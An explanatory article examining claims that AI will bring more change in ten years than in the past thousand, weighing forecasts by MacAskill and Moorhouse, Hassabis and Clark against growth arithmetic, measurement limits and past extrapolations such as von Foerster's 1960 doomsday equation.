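# Claims that AI will bring more change in ten years than in the past thousand, and how such forecasts have fared

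## The claim, who makes it and what it rests on

Some researchers, company heads and forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring at least a hundred years' worth of technological progress within about ten years. This forecast is usually called "a century in a decade". Some people instead compare the coming decade with the Industrial Revolution, and the boldest comparison is with the past thousand years. The forecast covers all technology (medicines, materials, machines, scientific theories), not only AI. Progress would speed up in every field because enormous numbers of AI systems would do most of the research.

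"Change" here can mean growth in what people know and can build, growth in what the economy produces, or a difference in how ordinary people live. These often don't happen together. For example, researchers may discover a drug many years before any patient takes it.

### Basic terms

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything it produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world, adjusted for inflation. Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. Research productivity is how much scientific and technological progress a given amount of research effort yields.

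Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate lead to large differences in size over time. The doubling time of a quantity that grows at a yearly rate *g* is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or about 23 years at 3% and about two years and eight months at 30%. Growth in world output of 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the usual rate, is called explosive growth.

An AI model is a computer program that gains its abilities by training on very large amounts of data. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for writing and running code, to work through a long task without a person directing each step. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and much of the argument below depends on this.

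### The main versions of the claim

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, state the claim most fully in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper Forethought published on 11 March 2025. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress in AI keeps speeding up. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI able to speed up research could bring "a century of technological progress over just a few years". They ask the reader to imagine everything science and technology would produce by 2125 if progress continued at the last century's pace, and then to imagine all of it arriving in ten years. To illustrate this pace, they replay the century after 1925 at ten times its real speed. In this version, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear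 fission from the first atomic bomb test.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a decade is more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI without a collective agreement to slow down, though they concede that nobody can be sure of an intelligence explosion this century. They are less guarded in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they call a century in a decade "in fact what we should expect to see" and say it may begin before the end of the 2020s.

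MacAskill and Moorhouse make the thousand-year comparison in a footnote to their paper. "A century in a decade may well be an understatement", they write, and if so, the better comparison is with the great intellectual developments of the last millennium, including the printing press, the steam engine, calculus, democracy, capitalism and the scientific method. This is the nearest match to the popular claim that AI will bring more change in ten years than the past thousand years brought, which has no known single author. The footnote is weaker than that claim because MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the comparison in case their main estimate proves too low, and do not forecast a thousand years of change in ten.

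Three weeks after that paper, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have an enormous impact over the next decade, "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". *AI 2027* is a scenario, a detailed story of how AI development might go, with two alternative endings. Its main prediction gives a period but no quantity to measure, so a reader in 2035 would have to decide what "exceeding" meant before judging whether it came true.

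In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published on 18 June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution was, 10 times faster", over a decade instead of a century. He thought even this was "probably an underestimate". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he used nearly the same words on the 20VC podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. He expects AGI around 2030. Taken literally, his numbers mean a thousand years of change at the Industrial Revolution's pace in one decade, since that revolution lasted a century. But "impact" has no unit here, and Hassabis presents the comparison as a way to make the scale comprehensible, which is much weaker than an estimate. Dario Amodei,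 the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had earlier written of a "compressed 21st century".

The most recent prominent version of the claim is also the most definite. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson lecture in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. He told the audience of economists, bankers and officials that "the singularity is here", according to the text he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Clark uses "singularity" to mean a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, an idea he credits to the writer Vernor Vinge. Hassabis uses the word for the era that AGI will open, and places the present in its "foothills". Their positions are closer than these phrases suggest, because Clark refers only to the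 singularity's early stages in his introduction to the lecture.

Clark reasoned from a long-standing problem in economics, that research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown, so new ideas seem ever harder to find. AI could reverse the trend by adding far more researchers than any education system could train. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported his figures in *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026): about ten million human researchers today and perhaps a billion virtual ones in future, with one human scientist leading hundreds or thousands of them.

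Clark also cited an internal Anthropic model that forecasts US output of $44 trillion by 2030, against just over $30 trillion now, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). He admitted that the number "sounds very outlandish" but said that it followed if the technology kept improving. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists started from a baseline of $33.5 trillion in 2030, with growth of about 2% a year. Their modest scenario adds 1.6% to that baseline and their substantial one adds 8.3%. Only the extreme scenario, in which AI takes over complex scientific work and improves itself, adds 32.4% and reaches $44 trillion. In that scenario, growth climbs to 15.4% a year around 2030, which would double output in just under five years but is only about half the rate that counts as explosive.

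Few people outside the AI companies seem to expect anything like it so soon. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported Clark's figure alongside a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which roughly four out of five people in each group thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030.

### Who has a stake

Clark began as a technology journalist, joined OpenAI in 2016 and later helped to found Anthropic. His financial interest is large. 字母榜 reported that *Forbes* estimated his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026. When he spoke in Bangkok, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, according to the news service 财联社 in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, runs the AI laboratory of one of the world's largest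 companies. He is also trying to speed up drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs, a spinout from the same group.

Two leaders of AI companies have acknowledged that their industry's claims can look self-interested. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, warned that AI companies praising the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists". At Stanford, Hassabis said some of his peers sounded far too certain, and wondered whether they had ulterior motives, such as raising money, for some of their messaging.

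The other authors are not selling AI models. MacAskill and Moorhouse write as researchers. *AI 2027* has five authors: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND; Thomas Larsen, who founded a policy organisation; Romeo Dean, who was studying computer science at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a blogger. But people who have spent years writing about the dangers of advanced AI have reputations tied to its importance, which is also an interest, though a milder one.

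AI company leaders have a financial stake in their forecasts, which is a reason to check them, and some can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress in AI. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the general public and AI experts all expected too little progress. Company leaders were almost the only ones to expect too much, and Todd found that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. That is a respectable record given their stake, but it concerns the abilities of AI systems and is little evidence about the wider economy. If a ten-year forecast slipped by the same proportion, the change could take as long as three decades.

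### The argument in four premises

The case for a century in a decade does not depend on trusting any of these people. Reduced to its skeleton, it runs as follows:

1. AI will do the work of human researchers.
2. The supply of such work will then multiply.
3. More research effort will speed up technology greatly.
4. The new technology will reach production and daily life within the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity with human researchers as the point at which AI systems together can perform almost all the mental work that research involves. In March 2025 they thought AI would likely reach that point within two decades, and possibly well within one.

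AI has since moved considerably closer to that bar. By October 2026, according to Clark, AI systems wrote software more capably and efficiently than the vast majority of the world's software engineers, and researchers at Anthropic produced almost ten times as much code as they had in the company's first four years. In mathematics, AI systems have supplied core insights for solving problems that had resisted people for decades, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and the Jacobian conjecture. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs developed largely by AI are in trials. Models can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely, and their skill with code has made them much better at both breaking into computer systems and defending them. In the interview reported by The Decoder, Hassabis still said AGI would require advances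 including continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. A list of solved problems also leaves out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which questions deserve a year's work, coordinating with other teams and waiting days for an experiment to finish.

The multiplication premise follows from the fact that software, unlike people, can be copied quickly. Clark opened the Bangkok lecture by remarking that there is one of him and that he took almost 40 years to make. A company that has trained one capable model can run a second copy for the price of the computing. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these allow the "population" of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows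 by about 4% a year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, and dividing that by 4% gives their claim that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort. The ratio compares growth rates, not amounts, so AI could still contribute very little at the start. The faster growth becomes important only when AI effort is close to matching human effort.

Their conclusion holds even if these trends slow sharply. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after parity, which still makes it about ten million times larger after a decade. They also don't rely on AI speeding up its own improvement through better software, a feedback loop to which they give roughly even odds.

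Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse build both effects into a simple model and find that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end. That would be an enormous increase by historical standards, but it is far less than a factor of ten million. Most of the serious disagreement is over whether thinking done by AI can substitute for the other things research requires, such as laboratories, pilot plants and trials on human patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply in part that overall progress is an average across fields. They would count a century's worth of development even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and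 subjects that rely heavily on simulation advanced far enough.

That reply shows why the fourth premise has to be separate. A decade of great advances in mathematics with no new medicines might count as a century of technological progress, but few people living through it would say their lives had changed more than their ancestors' had in a hundred years, let alone a thousand. For change in the physical world, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on what they call an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that build more robots, until human labour no longer limits output. They expect it to start gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable machines. They also stress that people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. For decision-makers, they suggest, a tenfold acceleration would be like living through the ordinary century while awake for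 only one hour and forty minutes a day. They raise this as a danger, but slow decisions are equally a reason to expect new technology to spread slowly.

The conclusion depends on a chain of premises, so it warrants less confidence than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all of them together about a 41% chance. The timing adds to the difficulty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, wrote in May that an AI system able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years. Even then, laboratories, factories and regulators would still have to do their part before the decade ended.

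A separate argument, from history, does not depend on any of the four premises. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, starts from a graph of world output over the last two thousand years, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises. People who lived when output took many centuries to double would have found growth of 3% a year absurd. On this view, another large acceleration would continue an old pattern, so anyone who expects the present rate to last bears more of the burden of proof. However, the graph cannot show that the next acceleration will come this decade rather than in a later century, or that AI will cause it.

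## What "more change than in a thousand years" would mean in numbers

Whether the next ten years bring more change than the past thousand depends on what is measured. It could be the abilities of AI systems, technology in general, economic output, or the way people live and govern themselves, and a forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

A prediction in 2022 that enormous change was about to happen would have been right about AI but wrong about the world economy. In early 2023 the best AI models did little better than random guessing on a test of difficult science questions. By March 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they outscored people who held or were studying for doctorates in science. Meanwhile, world output grew by 3.3% in 2023 and by 3.4% in both 2024 and 2025, almost exactly the average rate since 2000.

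Output could also grow much faster than daily life changes. Second Thoughts describes a hypothetical project, launched in 2055, that lands ten thousand robots on the dwarf planet Ceres. The robots build copies of themselves until, by 2075, there are ten trillion. Nobody loses a job, because nobody worked on Ceres before. Total output would rise enormously, while many people on Earth might live much as they did before.

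### Output added and output multiplied

World output is the easiest of these to put numbers on. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* covers the years 1 to 2025 by combining three sets of estimates. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards, then extends them back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, an academic group, and back to year 1 with growth rates from the economist Angus Maddison. Figures are in international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries. Joining Maddison's own estimates directly to the World Bank's at 1990 is simpler and gives world output of about $265 billion in the year 1000 and $180 trillion in 2025, at 2021 prices, a rise of about 680-fold.

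If "change" means added output, nearly all of today's $180 trillion world economy counts as change since the year 1000, because output was so small then. To add as much again by 2035, the economy would have to double, which takes growth of 7.2% a year, only about twice the present rate of 3.4%. Even at the present rate, output doubles in a little under 21 years, and each doubling adds about as much as the previous thousand years did.

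Any steadily growing economy meets this test once per doubling time, because each doubling adds as much to output as all the growth before it. On Maddison's figures, China's output grew by about 8% a year between 1989 and 2008, so even without AI it added more than a thousand years' worth of growth roughly every nine years.

If "change" means multiplication, world output would have to rise another 680-fold in ten years, to about $122,000 trillion in 2035. That would take growth of 92% a year, compared with 7% on the additive reading. If *M* is today's output divided by output in the year 1000, the required yearly growth is *M*^(1/10) − 1 on the multiplicative reading and (2 − 1/*M*)^(1/10) − 1 on the additive one. Multiplication is the fairer way to compare distant periods, since an extra trillion dollars is less than 1% of output now but would have been almost four times the entire world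 economy in 1000.

The gap is smaller when measured per person. Average income has risen about 22-fold since 1000, from roughly $1,000 a year to $21,900. Adding the same amount again in ten years would take growth of 6.9% a year, compared with 2.4% in 2025. Another 22-fold rise would take 36% a year and bring average income to nearly half a million dollars. The rest of the 680-fold rise in total output came from population, which grew about 31-fold and cannot grow nearly that much by 2035. Another 680-fold rise in a decade would therefore require an average income of roughly $14 million.

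Fitting a century of growth into a decade would require a smaller increase in output than matching the multiplication of the past thousand years. At 3% a year, about the average since 1913, output grows 19-fold in a century. Growing that much in ten years would take 34% a year, slightly above the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Income per person has grown more slowly, by about 1.7% a year since 1913, which amounts to a fivefold rise in a century. Matching that in a decade would take 18% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress in a decade, which does not commit them to either growth rate. Even the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists shows US growth of 15.4% around 2030, well below 34%. If that rate lasted ten years, output would rise about fourfold, which easily passes the additive test but is far less than a century's 19-fold increase.

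The comparison also depends on which thousand years people mean. According to *The World Economy*, the OECD Development Centre's summary of Maddison's work, world population grew by only a sixth between the years 1 and 1000, and income per person did not grow. Total output therefore also grew by about a sixth, which today's world economy does in under five years. From 1000 to 1820, income per person rose by about half and population fourfold, so total output grew roughly sixfold. Repeating that in a decade would take growth of about 20% a year. The thousand-year test is hard mainly because of growth in the last two centuries.

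These early figures are rough. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, found that researchers estimate historical populations mostly by educated guesswork, often by adjusting older guesses, so a recent dataset may contain numbers 40 to 100 years old. The demographic historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 book many later estimates rely on, joked that on rare occasions they "pulled figures out of the sky". Newberry also found no reliable way to combine the Maddison Project's early regional figures into a world total. Income is uncertain too. The economists Elio Lo Cascio and Paolo Malanima put Western European income per person in 1000 at about twice Maddison's estimate. Even if world output in 1000 was double Maddison's figure, the multiplicative reading would need growth of 79% a year instead of 92%, and the additive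 reading would still need 7.2%.

### Why output figures miss new goods

A more serious problem is that the goods have changed. To work out how much more people consume than their ancestors did, statisticians divide spending by a price index, which tracks the prices of things on sale, such as candles at one date, lamp oil at another and electric bulbs later. The Yale economist Nordhaus (1996) tested this method on light in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, because light is the same whatever produces it. He worked with wood fires, oil lamps and light meters, as the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, the unit of brightness, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour.

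The price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992 by the conventional index, which tracks the prices of the things people bought to make light, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017). The price of a lumen-hour fell more than a hundredfold. If the conventional index rose threefold, a household that spent the same amount on lighting at both dates would appear to be buying a third as much light as before, when it was really buying over a hundred times as much. Nordhaus calculated that traditional price indexes had understated the growth of light output since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

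Growth in output per person can hide much larger changes in particular goods. In the United Kingdom, output per person in 2000 was 15 times its 1800 level, but *Seven centuries of energy services* reports that each person used 6,500 times as much artificial light. The cost of light had fallen to less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 level. Few goods changed as much as lighting. A nail from the 1700s would be quite recognisable today, and *The Price of Nails since 1700* finds that the real price of nails, adjusted for quality, fell about 15-fold from its peak, far less than the price of light.

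Entirely new goods are harder still, because they have no earlier price to compare. Economists sometimes ask whether a shopper with $1,000 would rather order from the Sears, Roebuck catalogue of 1893 or the one of 1993. Official price indexes imply that the money buys over ten times as much at 1893 prices. But the 1993 catalogue is full of things that nobody in 1893 had imagined, so no amount of money could buy them from the earlier catalogue.

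If output figures miss much of the improvement since 1800, a 680-fold rise understates the change of the past thousand years, and a decade would have to bring more change than calculated above to match it. The same figures could miss much of what AI brings. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI running costs fall tenfold each year. At that rate, AI of a fixed ability gets 3,000 times cheaper in about three and a half years, a fall that took British lighting two centuries. If customers kept paying the same monthly subscription, very little of this would show up in GDP. It would also do little for daily life until people found uses for the extra computing.

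### Measures with a ceiling, and broader ones

Some of the largest changes in how people live cannot happen again at the same size. In the year 1000, according to the OECD Development Centre, about a third of babies died in their first year and life expectancy at birth was about 24 years. By the end of the twentieth century, life expectancy was 66. Far fewer than a third of babies now die in their first year, so better medicine cannot save that large a share again.

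The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How Big Future Change*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that many measures have less room left to change than they have already changed. Only a small percentage of people once lived in cities, and now more than half do, so even if everyone moved to a city, the change would be smaller than the one that has already happened. Hanson lists many similar measures, including literacy, the share of countries that are democratic, and engine efficiency, which has reached half or more of the theoretical maximum. These could change as much again only by reversing, for example if most people forgot how to read. If such measures covered most of what people care about, future change would have to be smaller than past change, whatever AI could do.

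Hanson doubts that familiar measures such as city living and literacy cover most change. People think of them because they are among the things that changed most in recent centuries. Even if change continued at a steady rate overall, the measures that moved furthest in the past would usually not be the ones that move furthest next. Hanson suggests checking this against history by finding what changed most between 500 and 1000, as people in 1000 would have seen it, and seeing whether those same things changed more or less between 1000 and 1500. A ceiling on familiar measures is therefore weak evidence against the claim, but it is a good reason for forecasters to name measures that still have room to move. The share of research that machines carry out, for example, still has most of its range ahead of it.

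The historian Ian Morris has tried to build a single measure that is broader than output. Morris's index of social development covers 15,000 years and compares Eastern and Western societies, according to the publisher of the book, Princeton University Press. It adapts the United Nations' method for measuring human development, which combines several indicators into one score. Morris scores four traits:

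- energy capture, the amount of energy a society uses per person;
- organisation, which Morris judges by the size of the largest settlement;
- information technology;
- war-making capacity.

The index captures some things that GDP misses, but it is a poor test of the thousand-year claim. It follows the most developed region in East and West, so it shows little about how most people lived. Its early scores depend on estimates from archaeology. On a scale that includes computers and nuclear weapons, medieval scribes and archers score close to zero, so two of the four traits add little to the index for most of history. Deadlier weapons raise a society's score, but better health and wider political rights do not count directly. A decade of rapid AI progress might multiply the score for information technology but barely change the size of the largest city, so the overall result would depend on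 how much weight Morris gave to each. Morris (2013) began *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk about the book, by conceding that the past is not a very good guide to predicting the future.

Second Thoughts ranks the change instead of measuring it, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to grade technologies by their impact. The post gives a 10 to a combination of AI that can do nearly anything people can, robots that are almost as versatile, and advances in materials and manufacturing. Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb all rank lower, and the only earlier 10 is the rise of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species. This is an even bolder comparison than a thousand years, but the post predicts such AI within decades and describes massive change in the next few years as unrealistic. A ranking shows how big someone expects the change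 to be, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding in 2035 whether they were right.

### When technology speeds up and people do not

MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of the millennium's achievements includes inventions and scientific discoveries, but also Protestantism, the campaign to abolish slavery and the limited-liability company. Those three could not have much effect until millions of people changed their beliefs or their laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse show why this matters by imagining the century after 1925 replayed at ten times its real speed.

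In the replay, the Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year, and governments found the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. The United States starts its atomic bomb project in October 1926 and bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

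If everything sped up tenfold, including thought and conversation, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time. But if only technology sped up, people would have far less time to think about the same decisions. Robert Kennedy, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis. He believed that if the Americans had been given only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a quite different course, "filled with far more risks".

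Institutions have fixed schedules as well. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times faster, it would advance as much during a month's wait as it used to in ten months. A president's four-year term would see forty years' worth of inventions. A child who started school with the technology of 1925 would leave twelve years later with that of 2045.

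A decade could therefore bring a century's worth of new technology but less than a century's worth of change in how people live. Much of the difference between 1925 and 2025 is political, such as the end of the European empires and the spread of feminism and human rights. AI could draft new constitutions quickly, but people would still have to argue over them, vote on them and learn to live under them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help significantly with decisions, but not enough to remove the delay.

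The table below turns the main readings into tests that someone could apply in 2035. Money is in international dollars at 2021 prices.

| Reading | What ten years would have to bring | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | AI that can do almost all the mental work of research | AI systems finish whole research projects, in most fields, that experts rate as highly as human work |
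| Technology | As many advances as 1925–2025 brought | Working medicines, machines and materials that specialists in 2025 did not expect until about 2125 |
| Output added, a thousand years | One doubling (7% a year) | World output of $360 trillion |
| Output multiplied, a century | A 19-fold rise (34% a year) | World output of about $3,500 trillion |
| Output multiplied, a thousand years | A 680-fold rise (92% a year) | World output of about $122,000 trillion |
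| Income per person multiplied, a thousand years | A 22-fold rise (36% a year) | Average income of about $485,000 |
| Daily life and government | Changes as large as those since 1925, or since 1000 | Very large shifts in measures chosen beforehand, such as years of healthy life, hours of paid work and who makes the laws |

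## The argument that history has been speeding up

The world economy would have to grow faster than its present rate of a little over 3% a year to pass most of the tests in that table. Some researchers argue that growth has sped up before and could do so again. The strength of this argument depends on why growth sped up and whether the cause still operates.

### An equation that reaches infinity

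The most famous version of the argument appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* with two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for the past two thousand years.

Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they can talk to one another. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale, which might make it better at overcoming hunger and other dangers, and its growth rate might then rise with its size. With slightly different letters from theirs, the equation is

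dN/dt = aN^(1+B)

Here N is the population, t is time in years, a is a positive constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. The route to infinity takes four steps:

1. Divide both sides by N. The growth rate is then aN^B. If B is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, the rate rises as the population grows, which is hyperbolic growth.
2. Collect the terms in N on one side, and integrate from a starting population N₀ at time zero. The result is 1/N^B = 1/N₀^B − aBt.
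3. The right-hand side shrinks by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero at a definite time, T = 1/(aBN₀^B). But 1/N^B can only be zero if N is infinite.
4. Let τ be the number of years left before T. The growth rate works out at 1/(Bτ) and the doubling time at τ(1 − 2^(−B)).

When B is 1, every doubling takes half of the remaining time. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one. Exponential growth, by contrast, eventually passes any number but never reaches infinity.

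Von Foerster's group fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, the earliest for the time of Christ. They found a B of about 1.01, and the curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. It reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted that date from the population figures of their own day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

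Extended backwards, the curve puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. An equation can closely match two thousand years of data and still be badly wrong outside that period.

### What happened to the doomsday forecast

The table below shows when the population should have reached each size, calculated from the constants in the 1960 paper. The actual dates come from Hart (2026), in *News just in*.

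| World population | Date by the formula | Time to next doubling, by the formula | Actual date | Actual time to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1646 | 191 years | Late 1400s | Over 300 years |
| 1 billion | 1838 | 95 years | 1805 | 121 years |
| 2 billion | 1933 | 47 years | 1926 | 48 years |
| 4 billion | 1980 | 23 years | 1974 | 48 years |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 12 years | 2022 | No doubling expected |
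| 16 billion | 2015 | 6 years | Not reached | |
| 32 billion | 2021 | 3 years | Not reached | |

The forecast did well for about three decades. The world reached four billion people six years earlier than the formula predicted, and in 1987 *Science* published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993.

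After that the gap became enormous. For the start of 2026, the formula gave more than 200 billion people. The actual population a month before the predicted doomsday was about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Many governments now worry about low birth rates instead. Hart reports that, on the best current estimates, the population will peak at 10.3 billion late this century.

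The formula required the population growth rate to keep climbing, but the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). The totals still stayed close to the formula's curve for another 25 years, because the population in the late 1960s was slightly ahead of the curve and still growing fast. Anyone checking the totals in 1990 would have called the forecast a success, although its central assumption had already failed.

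At least part of the paper was a joke, and von Foerster did not expect infinitely many people. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the forecast's margin of error, more than five years, was too wide to justify naming a day. Some readers missed the joke, including Time, which reported in 1960 that von Foerster was predicting the extinction of the human race with "earnest and scholarly equations".

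*Science* returned to the paper this autumn with a short article by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says the article covers the model's novelty, early success and eventual failure. Rocha, who discussed the original paper with von Foerster in person, thinks Birchenall overlooked that paper's tongue-in-cheek side. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves, and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

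The paper's closing pages support Rocha. In them, von Foerster's group proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculates that it would have to halve the birth rate and cut the average family to just over two children. Both have since fallen almost exactly that far. Women had about five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, by Hart's figures, and annual births have fallen from 32 per thousand people to 16. The group expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families. Cohen criticizes them for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children.

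The date can be excused as a joke, but the extrapolation was still wrong. The curve fitted two thousand years of history, then failed within one working lifetime because it didn't account for why people have children.

### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarises both in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Kremer's explanation is a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

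The loop speeds up because an idea, unlike other resources, can serve any number of people at once. Two farmers cannot plant different crops on the same patch of land, but any number of farmers can use the same method of ploughing. Thomas Jefferson compared an idea to a candle flame, which can light another candle without growing dimmer. One discovery can therefore raise output everywhere, and a world with twice as many people should make roughly twice as many discoveries.

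A simple version of the model yields von Foerster's equation. Food output is Y = A × P^α, where A is the level of technology and P is the population. The exponent α is less than one because the amount of land is fixed, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. Food per person is then A/P^(1−α).

If, as Thomas Malthus assumed, people multiply until food per person is back at bare subsistence, then P^(1−α) must stay proportional to A, so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. With α at one half, a 1% improvement in technology supports 2% more people. If technology also improves at a rate proportional to the number of people who might have ideas, the population's growth rate is proportional to the population, which is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1.

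Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. That is somewhat above von Foerster's figure and far from the zero that exponential growth would imply.

His data stop just before the link between output and population growth broke down. In Kremer's model, extra output leads to more people, as it did for most of history. But as countries grew richer, families became smaller. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at about 1.7% a year.

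People still have ideas that raise output, but more output no longer leads to more people. Without that link, there is no obvious reason for growth to keep accelerating. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the loss of this link to explain how world output can have accelerated over ten thousand years even though income per person in the richest economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150.

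### Growth in jumps

Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with sudden changes between them. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998), he fitted two million years of estimated world output with three "growth modes" (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own fixed doubling time.

In the version Hanson finished in 2000, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting (which includes all foraging), every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. World output has never doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's model, industry complements farming instead of replacing it, so the transition is gradual and the economy has not yet reached industry's full growth rate. Output has doubled roughly every 15 years since the Second World War, according to Hanson's figures, reproduced in Afflictor's *Are We Nearing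 A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?*

Output therefore doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between nine and 16 days. Even with a doubling time of 16 days, output would grow 680-fold in about five months, as much as it grew in the past thousand years.

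Hanson also found that output grew by a factor of a few hundred within each mode before the next one took over. By Maddison's figures, output has grown a little more than a hundredfold since 1820. After one or two more doublings, it would have grown about as much in the industrial mode as it did in the earlier ones, which is why Hanson thought a new mode might appear within the next century.

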